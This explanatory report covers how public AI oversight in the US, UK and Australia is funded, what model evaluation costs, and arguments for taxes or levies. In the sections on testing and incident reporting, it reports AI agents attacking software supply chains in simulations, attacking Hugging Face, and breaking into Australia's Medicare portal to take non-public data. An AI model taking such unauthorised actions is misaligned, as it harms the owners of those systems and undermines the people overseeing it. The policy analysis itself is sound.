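# Paying for AI oversight with taxes, and what it costs in civil liberties

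## What does public oversight of AI involve, and what does it cost now?

In AI oversight, outsiders check how companies and other organisations build, test and use artificial intelligence systems. Some overseers can order changes or impose fines, while others can only publish what they find. The United Kingdom and the United States each announced a public institute for this work in November 2023. Since then, legislators have argued about how large such bodies should be, what they may demand from companies and who should pay for them.

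Public oversight of AI focuses mostly on frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models of their time, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. A model is the trained core of an AI system. It consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, that turn an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer or an action. Training and running a model takes processing power, or compute. A handful of firms know in detail what the newest models can do, and much of public oversight is an attempt to get that knowledge to people outside those firms.

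### The tasks

Draft legislation in the US Congress gives a fairly full picture of what public oversight of AI involves. In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican from California, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat from Massachusetts, released a discussion draft, the House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026). It would write the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) into law. CAISI is a small body inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement agency, and already evaluates advanced models.

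Public oversight of AI involves measuring what AI systems can do, how fast they improve and where people use them. Under the draft, CAISI would follow trends in AI progress in the United States and among its competitors. Evaluators also test individual models by giving them tasks, some of which would be dangerous outside a simulation, and recording what they do. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra this way and reported in September 2026 that, in simulations, the model attacked software supply chains without authorisation.

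Under the draft, federally licensed private auditors would check whether a frontier developer obeys the law's transparency rules and judge whether its plan for preventing catastrophes is good enough. Investigations start after something has gone wrong. The draft defines a "critical safety incident" as unauthorised access to a model's weights, failure of its safeguards, or loss of control over it. In July, within weeks of the draft, OpenAI disclosed that one of its models had gone out of control and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI tools, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*.

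Finally, oversight involves enforcement through orders, fines or the refusal of a licence. The US Bureau of Industry and Security, which controls exports of advanced chips, has powers of this kind, as does the European Union's AI Office, which supervises the makers of general-purpose models. CAISI has none, and some legislators want to keep it that way. Representative Ted Lieu's April 2026 bill, the *American Leadership in AI Act*, would give CAISI no enforcement authority and no right to demand data. It would also bar federal, state and local agencies from using what a company shared with CAISI to regulate that company. Firms would presumably share more on those terms, but if an evaluator found something alarming in a company's files, regulators could not use it to act against the company.

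The rules also need to define whom they cover. The Obernolte–Trahan draft uses a compute threshold, an amount of training compute above which legal duties apply, and sets it at 10^26 operations. A company counts as a frontier developer if it trains a model above that threshold and had more than $50 million in revenue the year before. If its revenue was above $500 million, it counts as a "large" frontier developer and has heavier duties. The draft defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in property damage, from a model assisting with weapons, committing crimes or cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control.

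### The proposal of 2021

The idea of a permanent public capacity for this work is older than any of these bodies. Whittlestone and Clark (2021) set it out at length in *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development*. Jess Whittlestone was then at a research centre in Cambridge, and Jack Clark was at Anthropic, a firm that such monitoring would cover.

One proposal is for governments to build and own systems that track AI, much as finance ministries use inflation figures to manage an economy. It was motivated by the complaint that governments learned about AI by calling in experts after trouble had already appeared. The proposal distinguishes two activities that are often confused: measurement, which is gathering information that reduces uncertainty about something, and monitoring, which is repeating the measurement over time to detect changes.

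Whittlestone and Clark wanted governments to test AI systems continuously, and used face recognition as their example. In 2018 a research project called Gender Shades found that commercial vision systems performed unevenly for people of different genders and skin types. A year later NIST evaluated more than a hundred face-recognition systems and found significant disparities between demographic groups. Each study covered the systems at only one point in time. Companies update these systems constantly, so one year's results are a poor guide to the product on sale the next.

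The paper describes several uses for monitoring AI. Regulators could check whether systems still met legal requirements, published rankings could help buyers compare products, and research money could go where progress lagged. Monitoring could also give governments early warning. The amount of compute used to train a language model is directly related to what the model can do, so a government that tracked where large amounts of compute were in use would know early which actors were about to have highly capable systems. The paper spends a few lines on this suggestion, and the later argument about monitoring data centres is based on the same observation.

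They advised starting with small pilot projects, each tied to a policy question that a department actually had, because they feared creating a measurement body whose output nobody in government would use. Contractors and universities could do part of the work, they said, but the state should set the objectives and keep the core data.

The 2021 paper also says in a footnote that governments would look at what is commercially available and would not seek more corporate information than an ordinary customer gets. Public testing has since gone well beyond that. AISI tested a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off, which no customer gets, as The Next Web reported in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). The 2021 paper therefore doesn't prove that AI monitoring can stay unintrusive, because it describes a more modest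 scheme than the one now in operation.

Whittlestone and Clark predicted that without such a scheme the information gap between governments and industry would widen, lawmaking would become hurried and ill-informed, and companies would pay for measurement that suited their commercial interests. These predictions are hard to judge because governments did adopt the scheme, on a small scale.

### What an overseer can look at

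How much monitoring intrudes depends mostly on what is being monitored. It intrudes least when it covers only published information: research papers, benchmark results, product documents and whatever a paying customer can observe. Nearly all the monitoring Whittlestone and Clark propose is of this kind.

Inspecting company records goes further, because they include safety plans, internal test results and incident reports that a firm would otherwise keep private. Access to the models themselves is more intrusive, because the weights are among a developer's most valuable secrets and a serious test may need a version without safeguards. Oversight can also extend to computing facilities and their customers. Data centre operators know how much processing power each customer rents, and requiring them to report large users would affect businesses and researchers who have never dealt with an AI regulator.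 The most intrusive oversight would cover what individuals ask a model, download, or run on a computer at home. Monitoring identifiable people, usually without their individual consent, is surveillance. Its most extreme form is the universal surveillance that some philosophers have discussed as a response to technologies that would let one person kill millions.

The order is rough. A company's records may contain its users' conversations, and then reading the records means reading the people.

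Still, the order follows how much is at stake for civil liberties, the freedoms that protect people against the state. They include privacy, free speech, freedom of association, fair procedure and protection from arbitrary searches, and many accounts add secure possession of property. Companies can claim some of these too. But an inspector who reads a frontier developer's safety plan affects a few firms, while one who reads chat logs could affect everyone who uses the product.

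### What governments spend

Arguments about funding AI oversight often use a few economic terms. A public good is a benefit, such as a flood barrier, that nobody can keep others from using and that one person's use doesn't diminish. An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people outside the decision that causes it, as when a developer earns the income from a new model and strangers bear part of the risk. Governments can pay for oversight from general revenue, which is tax money not reserved for a particular purpose, or through a levy, which is a charge on regulated firms that pays for their supervision.

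In the United States, an appropriation is Congress's decision to let an agency spend a stated sum. Congress often also passes an authorization, which approves a programme and names an amount for it, but an authorization alone provides no money.

FedScoop reports that CAISI received $10 million for fiscal year 2026, which ended on 30 September, and the same amount in each of the two previous years. That $10 million was part of $55 million for all of NIST's AI research and measurement, according to a letter in which Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, asked House appropriators for more funding.

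The White House requested $73.0 million for NIST's AI work in fiscal 2027, up from what it says was $56.0 million in 2026. According to the House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026), the charter for a July hearing, CAISI's budget would rise to $27 million. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026), by NIST's own budget staff, shows it rising from $11.0 million to $28.0 million. The difference seems to depend on whether about $0.9 million in routine adjustments is counted as part of CAISI's budget. Although the request would expand AI testing, it would cut NIST's total budget by more than half, or by about 28 percent excluding projects that members of Congress added for 2026.

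Legislators have proposed larger sums. Obernolte's separate bill on CAISI, H.R. 9363, provides $20 million a year, and the House science committee approved it on 25 June (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026). The broader Obernolte–Trahan draft sets the figure at $100 million a year for 2027 to 2029. According to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026), the draft would "appropriate" that money, but Roll Call reported it as an authorization, on top of fees from licensing the private auditors. Roll Call also noted that CAISI's authority would lapse three years after enactment. If the $100 million is only an authorization, appropriators could decline to provide it.

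Congress has appropriated nothing for the full fiscal year 2027, which began on 1 October. By 30 November none of the twelve annual spending bills had become law, according to IBTimes UK's *Congress Faces Dec 11 Shutdown Deadline*. The House had passed three and the Senate none. A stopgap law keeps agency funding largely at 2026 levels until 11 December, according to the law firm Akin's *The Midterms Reset The FY27 Appropriations Endgame* (2026). *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms* (Trapnell, 2026) reports that senators expected another stopgap lasting into February or March. At the start of December 2026, CAISI was therefore still running at roughly its old rate of $10 million a year.

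The Bureau of Industry and Security is much bigger. Congress raised its funding by 25 percent to $235 million for 2026, according to MacKenzie's *Minibus Boosts Funding for Key Tech Agencies, Programs*. MacKenzie, who writes for the same advocacy group, connects earlier underfunding with the smuggling of American chips into China. In November, the Senate Appropriations Committee proposed $414.2 million in *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*. The bureau controls exports of many goods besides AI chips, so only part of either sum is for AI oversight.

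| Body | Fiscal year | Amount | Standing in early December 2026 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | 2026 | $10m | Enacted | FedScoop |
| NIST, all AI work, including CAISI | 2026 | $56.0m | Enacted | House Science Committee |
| NIST, all AI work, including CAISI | 2027 | $73.0m | White House request | House Science Committee |
| CAISI, under H.R. 9363 | Each year | $20m | Approved in committee | FedScoop |
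| CAISI, under the Obernolte–Trahan draft | 2027–2029 | $100m a year | Discussion draft | Roll Call |
| Bureau of Industry and Security | 2026 | $235m | Enacted | MacKenzie |
| Bureau of Industry and Security | 2027 | $414.2m | Senate draft | Senate Appropriations Committee |

Spending on AI oversight is harder to isolate outside the United States. AISI is part of the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. In DSIT's *Supplementary Estimate 2025-26*, the budget line that names AI comes to £108.4 million in day-to-day spending and £238.3 million in capital, but it also covers broadband, the communications regulator and the data-protection regulator, so it gives almost no indication of AISI's budget. In February 2026 AISI put total funding for the Alignment Project, which funds research on keeping AI systems to their developers' intentions, at £27 million for 60 projects. That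 is roughly $36 million, or about three and a half times CAISI's annual budget, although outside partners contribute some of it. The EU's AI Office is part of the European Commission rather than a separate agency with its own budget. Australia announced its own institute in November 2025.

The American figures are small by almost any comparison. CAISI's yearly budget of $10 million comes to about 3 cents for each of the country's roughly 340 million residents, and $100 million would come to 29 cents. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion in capital spending for 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*. At that rate, the four companies spend CAISI's yearly budget in a little over seven minutes. This comparison only gives a sense of scale, since most of that money buys buildings and chips,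 and the cost of inspecting something does not necessarily grow with the cost of building it. It would be more useful to compare spending on oversight with the harm it could prevent. On that basis, the economist Charles Jones has estimated that far larger spending on AI risk could be justified.

### Why testing costs what it does

One reason is that people who can evaluate advanced models can easily earn more at the companies that build them, as Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told the House science committee in July. The White House request would give CAISI about $16 million more, which would pay for 34 new AI posts. That is about $470,000 a post, so a good part of the money would probably go to things other than salaries.

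Compute for the tests is probably the largest of those expenses, and its cost is rising because many current models work as agents. They take a long series of steps towards a goal, writing and running code, and use up tokens, the short chunks of text that a model reads and writes. An evaluator has to decide how many tokens to allow before stopping the attempt. In July 2026 AISI reported that tests with a fixed allowance can systematically understate what agents can do. It warned that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive", according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026).

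AISI found that success on cyber tasks rises roughly with the logarithm of the tokens spent, so each doubling of the allowance adds about the same number of percentage points. If a doubling adds three points, gaining nine points takes eight times as many tokens, and gaining thirty takes about a thousand times as many. Longer tasks also use more tokens. Across 211 software tasks and 78 cyber tasks, agents used thousands of tokens on a job that takes a human expert one minute, millions on a one-hour job and billions on a one-week job, according to The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents*. Between the one-minute job and the one-hour job, the expert's time grows sixtyfold while the agent's token use grows roughly a thousandfold.

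A single attempt at a task is still cheap. With a limit of 50 million tokens, AISI paid about $10 a run on average and always less than $60. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* reports that 21,730 runs on a public leaderboard for agents, across nine models and nine benchmarks, cost $40,000, or less than $2 each. Week-long tasks cost much more. At $60 for 50 million tokens, an attempt that used a billion tokens would cost $1,200. A hundred such tasks with ten attempts each would cost $1.2 million for one model, and testing eight models would use up nearly all of CAISI's present budget before it paid any staff. This is a rough calculation, and prices differ a great deal between models.

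More compute does not help on every test. The Decoder reported that on a medical benchmark, all the models levelled off within the standard compute allowance. Prices also fall fast. *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence* (Cottier, 2025) estimates that the cost of a given level of performance falls between 9-fold and 900-fold a year. But waiting for lower prices would defeat the purpose of oversight, because by the time a dangerous capability is cheap to test for, it is also cheap to use. Cottier argues that thorough evaluation in advance costs millions of dollars a year.

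An underfunded tester covers fewer models, and its results also tend to be too reassuring, because an agent that ran out of tokens looks the same in a table as one that could not do the task.

Some costs are less visible, such as the work of reading what the agents did. The transcripts can be very long, and AISI has released a software tool, Transect, to make them easier to read. In October 2026 AISI also reported that it had changed the security of the environment where it tests for dangerous capabilities, and that more work was to come. The total cost for CAISI is not yet known. Obernolte thinks it will eventually be close to $100 million a year, and in June he offered an amendment to put that sum into H.R. 9363. FedScoop reported that he then withdrew it because nobody could yet know exactly what CAISI would need.

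## Why should taxpayers pay for it?

American AI testing would be cheap even at the $100 million a year that Obernolte expects CAISI to need eventually, but OpenAI or its customers could pay for it as easily as taxpayers could. The case for tax money rests on four arguments. Everyone benefits from safety against AI disasters, so markets supply too little of it. Developers put people at risk who cannot bargain with them. Companies hold information that the public needs, and they may report it late. And people who enjoy protection owe a fair share of its cost. Some of these arguments support government action more strongly than they support paying for it from general revenue.

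### Why people would not pay voluntarily

If a testing programme cost $34 billion and lowered the chance of human extinction by one in ten thousand, it would cost each of 340 million Americans $100. US agencies value a life at about $10 million when they decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost. By that standard, the programme would be worth $1,000 to each person.

But none of them would contribute out of self-interest alone. One person's $100 pays for a 340-millionth of the programme, and the extra safety is worth less than a thousandth of a cent to that person. If everyone else pays, the person is safe anyway. This problem, called free-riding, is the standard reason for funding public goods through taxes, which make everyone contribute.

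AI oversight only partly fits this description. A hospital that buys an AI system wants to know whether it works, and will pay someone to find out. A developer tests its own product because customers leave when it fails. Markets undersupply tests that mostly protect people who are not customers, such as tests of whether a model would break into their computers or help someone make a weapon.

Even for those tests, the public-good argument doesn't by itself justify a tax-funded institute. A legislature could order developers to run the tests at their own expense, much as it orders carmakers to fit brakes. That would supply the public good with very little public spending. But a company's own tests can't give outsiders a check that is independent of the company, and the need for such a check is the best argument for using tax money.

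Legislatures undersupply public goods too. In 2005 Congress told NASA to find and track at least 90 percent of near-Earth objects 140 metres or larger by 2020. The economist Judith Chevalier notes in *Existential AI risk* (2025) that the project was largely unfunded at first, and that serious work on deflecting asteroids began only in 2015. Protection from asteroids is among the purest public goods, yet Congress was slow to pay for it, so a market failure in AI safety doesn't guarantee that the government will do better.

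### Risks to people outside the deal

The risk that a new model poses to strangers is an externality, but not every externality requires government action. Ronald Coase argued in 1960 that if bargaining is cheap, the people affected can reach a deal with whoever causes the problem. A household can pay a noisy neighbour to stop, or accept money to put up with the noise.

Nobody can bargain that way over a frontier model. Hundreds of millions of people would each have to negotiate over a small risk that they can't measure, and most of them will never hear about the training run. Lawsuits can make a company more careful if victims can identify who harmed them and the company can afford to pay. But a company can't lose more than it owns, so once a disaster is large enough to bankrupt it, the threat of damages gives it no reason to take more care to avoid a larger one, and after human extinction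 nobody would be left to bring a lawsuit.

Developers bear some of the risk themselves, since their staff would die too, but the Stanford economist Charles Jones thinks competition weakens their incentive to be careful. In an interview with Gilson (2026) for Stanford's business school, he described the problem as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party's sensible choice leaves all of them worse off. Each laboratory reasons that the danger will exist whether or not it slows down, and that it may be safer than its rivals, so it keeps racing. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) calls the externalities huge and the outcome without intervention almost certainly inefficient, meaning that some other arrangement could make some people better off without making anyone worse off.

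This is a strong argument for regulation but a fairly weak one for general taxation. The usual remedy for an externality is to charge whoever causes it, and Jones himself raises the idea of a tax on AI chips. If taxpayers pay for the inspectors, developers pass one more of their costs on to other people.

### What companies know, and when they tell

In 2026 AI agents got into real computer systems without authorisation several times, and outsiders relied on the companies to find out what had happened. The best documented case concerns Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. OpenAI had asked an internal agent that lacked the usual safeguards of its public models to research medical spending. Early on 19 June, Australian time, the agent got into a Medicare statistics portal and retrieved non-public data, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which drew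 on documents tabled in parliament.

Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that OpenAI started a wider review of its models' actions after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July. By 12 August its security team had recorded the Medicare incident. On 10 September it emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at an address for tip-offs from the public. Staff found the email about a day and a half later and confirmed the weakness on 15 September. The Prime Minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of it nine days after the email arrived, and the public learned of it on 24 September.

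Eighty-three days passed between the access and the email. OpenAI took up to 54 days to find the incident and at least 29 more to report it. A legal deadline for reporting would have shortened only the second period, because a company cannot report what it has not noticed. Finding incidents sooner requires monitoring, either by the company or by the organisation whose system the agent enters. Australia's own systems missed the breach, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the investigation would examine why, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

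The harm was small. The defence minister said that the portal held only aggregated data on healthcare use, and OpenAI said its review had found no evidence of access to patient records. The incident is therefore weak evidence that agents are about to cause a catastrophe. It is better evidence of a problem with reporting, because the government learned of the breach only after OpenAI looked for it and sent an email. Australia might have noticed a more damaging breach sooner, but an agent that quietly copied patient records could have been just as hard to detect.

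OpenAI may not have been hiding anything. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised at a parliamentary hearing on 6 October and said that staff had treated the breach as a technical matter and had wanted to reach their technical counterparts. The information argument does not require bad faith, because people who know about a problem but are little harmed by it have little reason to hurry.

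The Cyprus Mail reports that Anthropic, Google and Meta have also disclosed that their agents reached external systems. Anthropic told the Australian inquiry that it had reviewed hundreds of millions of transcripts and found nothing like the Medicare breach. That may well be true, but outsiders can't easily check it.

Some evidence suggests that embarrassment works without a new law. Kwon said OpenAI now monitors models in real time during training, and that this had let it alert New South Wales to another breach within 48 hours. But this was a single case, in the week before he had to face the committee. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* reports that he backed mandatory reporting of breaches.

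A duty to report would cost companies more than it would cost taxpayers, but taxpayers would still have to fund competent staff to read the reports, check them and respond. In November Australia announced plans for an AI safety regulator that could penalise companies for failing to report incidents rapidly or for refusing independent checks of their models by the country's AI Safety Institute. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) quotes the head of the Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, asking where the plan provided for people to do this work.

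The recommendation that the government accepted commits it only to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), and a bill is due in 2027. Maurice Chiodo, a mathematician at Cambridge, thinks policymakers should first consider enforcing existing laws against breaking into computers. Those laws could be used to punish a breach, but only after somebody has found it.

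### Owing a fair share

The fair-play argument, as H. L. A. Hart put it in 1955, is that when people accept restrictions under common rules, others who benefit owe them the same restraint in return. John Rawls developed the idea into a duty of fair play. Applied to AI oversight, it means that people who are safer because others pay for testing should pay too.

Robert Nozick objected in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) that people can't put you in their debt by giving you something you never asked for, just as neighbours who entertain the street over loudspeakers can't oblige you to take a turn at running the show. George Klosko replied in *The Principle of Fairness and Political Obligation* (1992) that a few benefits are different because practically anyone would want them, whatever else they wanted. National defence is his main example. He thinks people can owe something for such a benefit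 without asking for it, if it is worth the burden and everyone shares that burden fairly.

Fairness could require taxpayers to pay for protection from an AI catastrophe. But testing protects people only if someone acts on the results, and CAISI can't force anyone to. If its findings change nothing, taxpayers have received no protection and owe nothing. People who think the danger is imaginary will say they owe nothing for any AI oversight, and an appeal to fairness cannot settle that dispute.

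Fair shares can also be unequal. A developer's shareholders probably gain more from public confidence in AI than a farmer who never uses it, so the fair-play argument supports a mixture of taxes and industry charges at least as well as it supports taxes alone. The argument also depends heavily on the size of the benefit, which Jones has tried to estimate.

### Jones's estimate

Jones models the whole population as one typical person who divides income between consumption and "mitigation", which means anything that lowers the risk of extinction from AI. The danger comes once, after about ten years. Spending on mitigation leaves less to consume until then but raises the chance of surviving. The best amount to spend is the one at which another dollar of mitigation does as much good as another dollar of consumption.

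Jones rearranges that condition into a short formula:

share of income spent on mitigation ÷ share consumed = effectiveness × risk × value of life

Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when mitigation spending rises by 1 percent. Jones suggests at least 0.01, so that 1 percent more spending would bring a risk of 1 percent down to 0.9999 percent. For the risk itself he takes 1 percent over the next two decades. The value of life is the official $10 million divided by a year's consumption per person, about $56,000, which gives roughly 180. Then:

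0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%

By these numbers, the United States should spend about 1.8 percent of its GDP on reducing the risk. According to the interview with Gilson, 1 percent of GDP is more than $310 billion a year, so 1.8 percent would be over 50,000 times CAISI's current budget.

The full model replaces the fixed effectiveness figure with a curve on which each extra dollar achieves less than the one before. In the baseline case, the risk is 1 percent with no spending, and half of that risk would remain no matter how much was spent. Spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of the rest, bringing the total risk down to 0.75 percent. The best policy is to spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year for ten years, which leaves a risk of 0.67 percent. This share is so much higher than 1.8 percent mainly because the curve puts the effectiveness of spending at about 0.275 instead of 0.01.

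| Change from the baseline | Best share of GDP per year |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| Risk of 0.5% instead of 1% | 8.3% |
| Risk of 2% | 23.2% |
| Money can remove only a fifth of the risk | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes a fifth of the removable risk, not half | 7.2% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% |
| One future generation also counts | 29.5% |

Because all these inputs are uncertain, Jones also ran the model 10 million times with values drawn at random, such as a risk anywhere from zero to 2 percent. The best level of spending averaged 8.1 percent of GDP. In 33.1 percent of the runs, the best policy was to spend nothing, because the risk was very small or money did little to reduce it.

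Jones gives a simple test for those cases. It multiplies three numbers: the share of the removable risk that a year's GDP would remove (0.5 in the baseline), the number of years (10), and what people would pay to remove all of that risk (60 percent of a year's GDP). The baseline result is 3. When the result is below 1, even the first dollar does more good as consumption. If mitigation were a fifth as effective, the result would be 0.6. If the risk of extinction were 0.1 percent instead of 1 percent, it would be 0.3, so someone who believes that but accepts the rest of the baseline should, on this model, spend nothing.

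About 65 percent of the runs gave a share of at least 1 percent of GDP, and fewer than 2 percent gave a share between zero and 1 percent. The model's result is therefore almost always either a huge programme or none, so it is little help in judging an agency that costs $10 million or $100 million a year.

### How far to trust it

Two of the baseline figures are inconsistent. Jones puts the most that people would pay to remove all the removable risk at 60 percent of one year's GDP. But spending 15.8 percent of GDP a year for ten years adds up to 158 percent of one year's GDP and removes only two-thirds of that risk. The cause appears to be a mismatch of units. The model measures the value of life in years of consumption but counts ten years of spending as only one. If so, the baseline test result should be about 0.3 instead of 3, and the best policy in that case would be to spend nothing.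 The figures come from a March 2025 draft, and Jones repeated them in slides that August.

This problem does not undermine his simpler reasoning. At $10 million a life, removing a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 a person, which is more than a year's GDP per person. A programme that cost 1 percent of GDP for ten years would come to about $8,500 a person, and would be worth it if it cut the risk by at least 0.085 percentage points. Jones has no data on whether any programme could do that, only an assumption about effectiveness. In the draft he puts question marks beside both the 0.01 and the 1 percent. The August slides describe the argument as incomplete until someone can say how effective mitigation is.

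The risk figure rests on judgment. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of the existential risk was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the question. Danial Lashkari, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, lists reasons to distrust such forecasts in his slides, *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”*, including overconfidence and the effect of how a question is worded. He also quotes a former president of a leading society of AI researchers, who complained that many of the survey's questions started from the viewpoint of people already worried about extinction. Jones's 1 percent is well below the survey's median, so it allows for a good deal of exaggeration, but not for the possibility that the experts have no useful knowledge of the probability.

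Mitigation also covers much more than monitoring. It could include research on making AI systems safer, or building them more slowly. Lashkari points out that most proposals for reducing the risk would also affect how AI develops, so it is hard to treat mitigation as a separate purchase. Monitoring produces information, which lowers the risk only if an evaluator finds a danger, someone acts on the finding, and the action works.

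Still, a small monitoring programme does not need to achieve much to be worth its cost. At $10 million a life, the lives of 340 million Americans are worth $3.4 quadrillion, so spending $100 million a year would pay off if it lowered the yearly risk of extinction by one in 34 million. This argument for funding CAISI is weaker than it seems, because nobody could measure so small an effect, and the same calculation would justify almost any programme that someone sincerely believed in. A testing body could also increase the risk slightly by reassuring people about a dangerous model.

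The only cost in Jones's model is lost consumption. If mitigation meant reading people's conversations with chatbots, the model would leave out their loss of privacy. Including it would lower the best amount of spending, perhaps to zero for the most intrusive methods. Lashkari mentions catastrophes that do not end in death, such as the concentration of economic and political power. A monitoring system that gave a government much more power over its citizens could make that kind of catastrophe more likely while making extinction less likely, and a model that counts only deaths would include the benefit but not the harm.

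### Free-riding between states

Jones uses one typical person to stand for everybody, which leaves out the free-riding that makes public goods hard to pay for. His answer is what a society would spend if it could decide as a single person. Chevalier observes that Jones does not say who would spend the money, and suggests national governments as the natural candidates. A government can only tax its own citizens, so it can't make people in other countries contribute.

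A country that lowers the risk of extinction lowers it for everyone. Americans are about 4 percent of the world's population, so a US government that counted only American lives would ignore 96 percent of the people its oversight protected, and an Australian government that did the same would ignore more than 99 percent. Each would spend less than the world had reason to, and each could hope that the other would do the work. Jones uses Covid-19 as a comparison, but Chevalier thinks it is a poor guide for this reason. The United States gave up about 4 percent of its GDP in a pandemic with a mortality rate of around 0.3 percent, but people who stayed at home mainly protected themselves, and a government that paid for vaccines could give them to its own citizens first.

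She uses asteroid defence to see what governments spend when everyone benefits. She roughly estimates that the United States has spent at most $3 billion on it and has halved the yearly risk of an asteroid destroying all or a substantial part of the country, from 2.4 to 1.2 in a million. Over ten years, that lowers the risk by 12 in a million, which prevents about 4,000 expected deaths in a population of 340 million. That is around $750,000 per life saved, a tenth of the $7.5 million she takes as Jones's benchmark. Europe spends about half as much per person as the United States, and other countries spend almost nothing.

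Free-riding probably explains only some of this. The United States underspends by Jones's standard even if only American lives count, and in a 2023 survey only 9 percent of American adults thought NASA should not do this work. Chevalier suggests that people may regard extinction as less bad than the sum of the individual deaths, or may struggle to judge very small probabilities. In either case, official values of life are a poor guide to what voters will fund.

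AI creates a further difficulty because, unlike asteroids, it makes money. If the United States spent heavily on making AI safe, other countries could use the results for free. Chevalier warns that if the United States slowed its own developers down, countries with more to gain from quick profits might take greater risks and undo some of the benefit. The governments best placed to inspect frontier developers are also the ones whose economies gain most from them.

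Some benefits would go mostly to Australians, however. They would receive about 0.3 percent of the benefit of a lower extinction risk, but nearly all of the benefit of learning sooner that an AI agent had entered a Medicare portal.

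## Could AI companies or donors pay instead?

Besides general revenue, money for AI oversight could come from an AI tax reserved by law for that purpose, fees that regulated firms pay their regulator, firms that hire their own auditors, or donors. The legislature's choice affects how steady the funding is, how free examiners are to upset the companies they examine, who ultimately pays, and how much control voters keep.

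| Source | Stability | Independence from AI companies | Who finally pays | Democratic control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General revenue | Depends on a yearly vote | High | Taxpayers | Strong |
| Reserved AI tax | Follows the taxed activity up and down | Fairly high | AI companies and their customers | Strong at the start, weaker once the money flows by itself |
| Fees on regulated firms | High while the firms stay | Depends on how few they are and whether they can leave | Regulated firms and their customers | Moderate, since industry often helps to set the terms |
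| Auditors hired by firms | Lasts as long as the duty to have an audit | Low if the firm picks the auditor | Audited firms and their customers | Weak unless the state sets the standards |
| Philanthropy | Depends on a few donors | High, unless the donors own AI shares | Donors, and taxpayers through deductions | None |

These are tendencies, and the details of a law can change most of them.

### A tax on AI

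*Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) gives three reasons for such a tax. It could discourage harmful activities by making them more expensive. It could compensate people who bear AI's costs, such as residents whose electricity bills rise when data centres open nearby. It could also fund regulators. Laws on AI depend on somebody monitoring companies and investigating violations, but they seldom provide the money. Congress decides CAISI's funding each year, whereas a tax on the industry would bring in continuing revenue from the firms whose work creates the need for oversight.

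The two researchers also see practical advantages. Tax authorities already know how to assess and collect taxes, and companies already employ accountants. Most bills need 60 of 100 votes to overcome a filibuster in the US Senate, but a tax can pass by a simple majority through budget reconciliation. Senate rules exclude from reconciliation bills any provision whose effect on the budget is merely incidental, so Congress could probably pass the tax this way, but not a duty to let inspectors in.

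The hardest choice is what to tax. A tax on tokens, or on paid access to a model, is easy to collect at the point of sale. But a model in training isn't being sold yet, so the tax would miss the activity that worries overseers most. A tax on purchases of data-centre compute would cover training too, but large firms could avoid it by building their own data centres. Taxing their internal use would prevent this, but the tax would have to be a fixed amount per unit of compute because there is no sale price.

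A tax on data centres' electricity would cover both training and everyday use of AI, and utilities already meter that electricity. Faivre and Cen report that Virginia's legislators have approved what appears to be the first US tax tied directly to data centres' electricity use. But one building may run both a frontier model and a bank's payroll, and it is difficult to separate the electricity each uses. A tax on unusually high profits avoids most arguments about what counts as AI, but it collects nothing from a developer that is losing money. Faivre and Cen don't recommend a single tax base. For funding regulators, they suggest one that tracks the need for oversight, such as the compute used to train frontier models, and they think excess-profit taxes or user fees may fit better than a tax meant to change behaviour.

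Whatever the tax base, the revenue goes to oversight only if the statute reserves it. There would be plenty of competition for it. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a one-time tax on large AI companies, paid in stock, to start a public wealth fund, and Senator Mark Kelly wants technology firms to contribute to worker support, infrastructure and environmental repair. As Faivre and Cen describe them, neither plan is mainly about testing models. They acknowledge that reserving the money prevents the government from moving it when needs change. It also may not increase total funding for oversight, since legislators can cut the ordinary appropriation by whatever the tax brings in.

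The rate could be very low. To raise $100 million from the capital spending that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned for 2026:

$100 million ÷ $725 billion ≈ 0.014%

Raising $1 billion would take a rate of about 0.14 percent, or about $55 on a $40,000 AI chip. The lower rate would add about $5.50.

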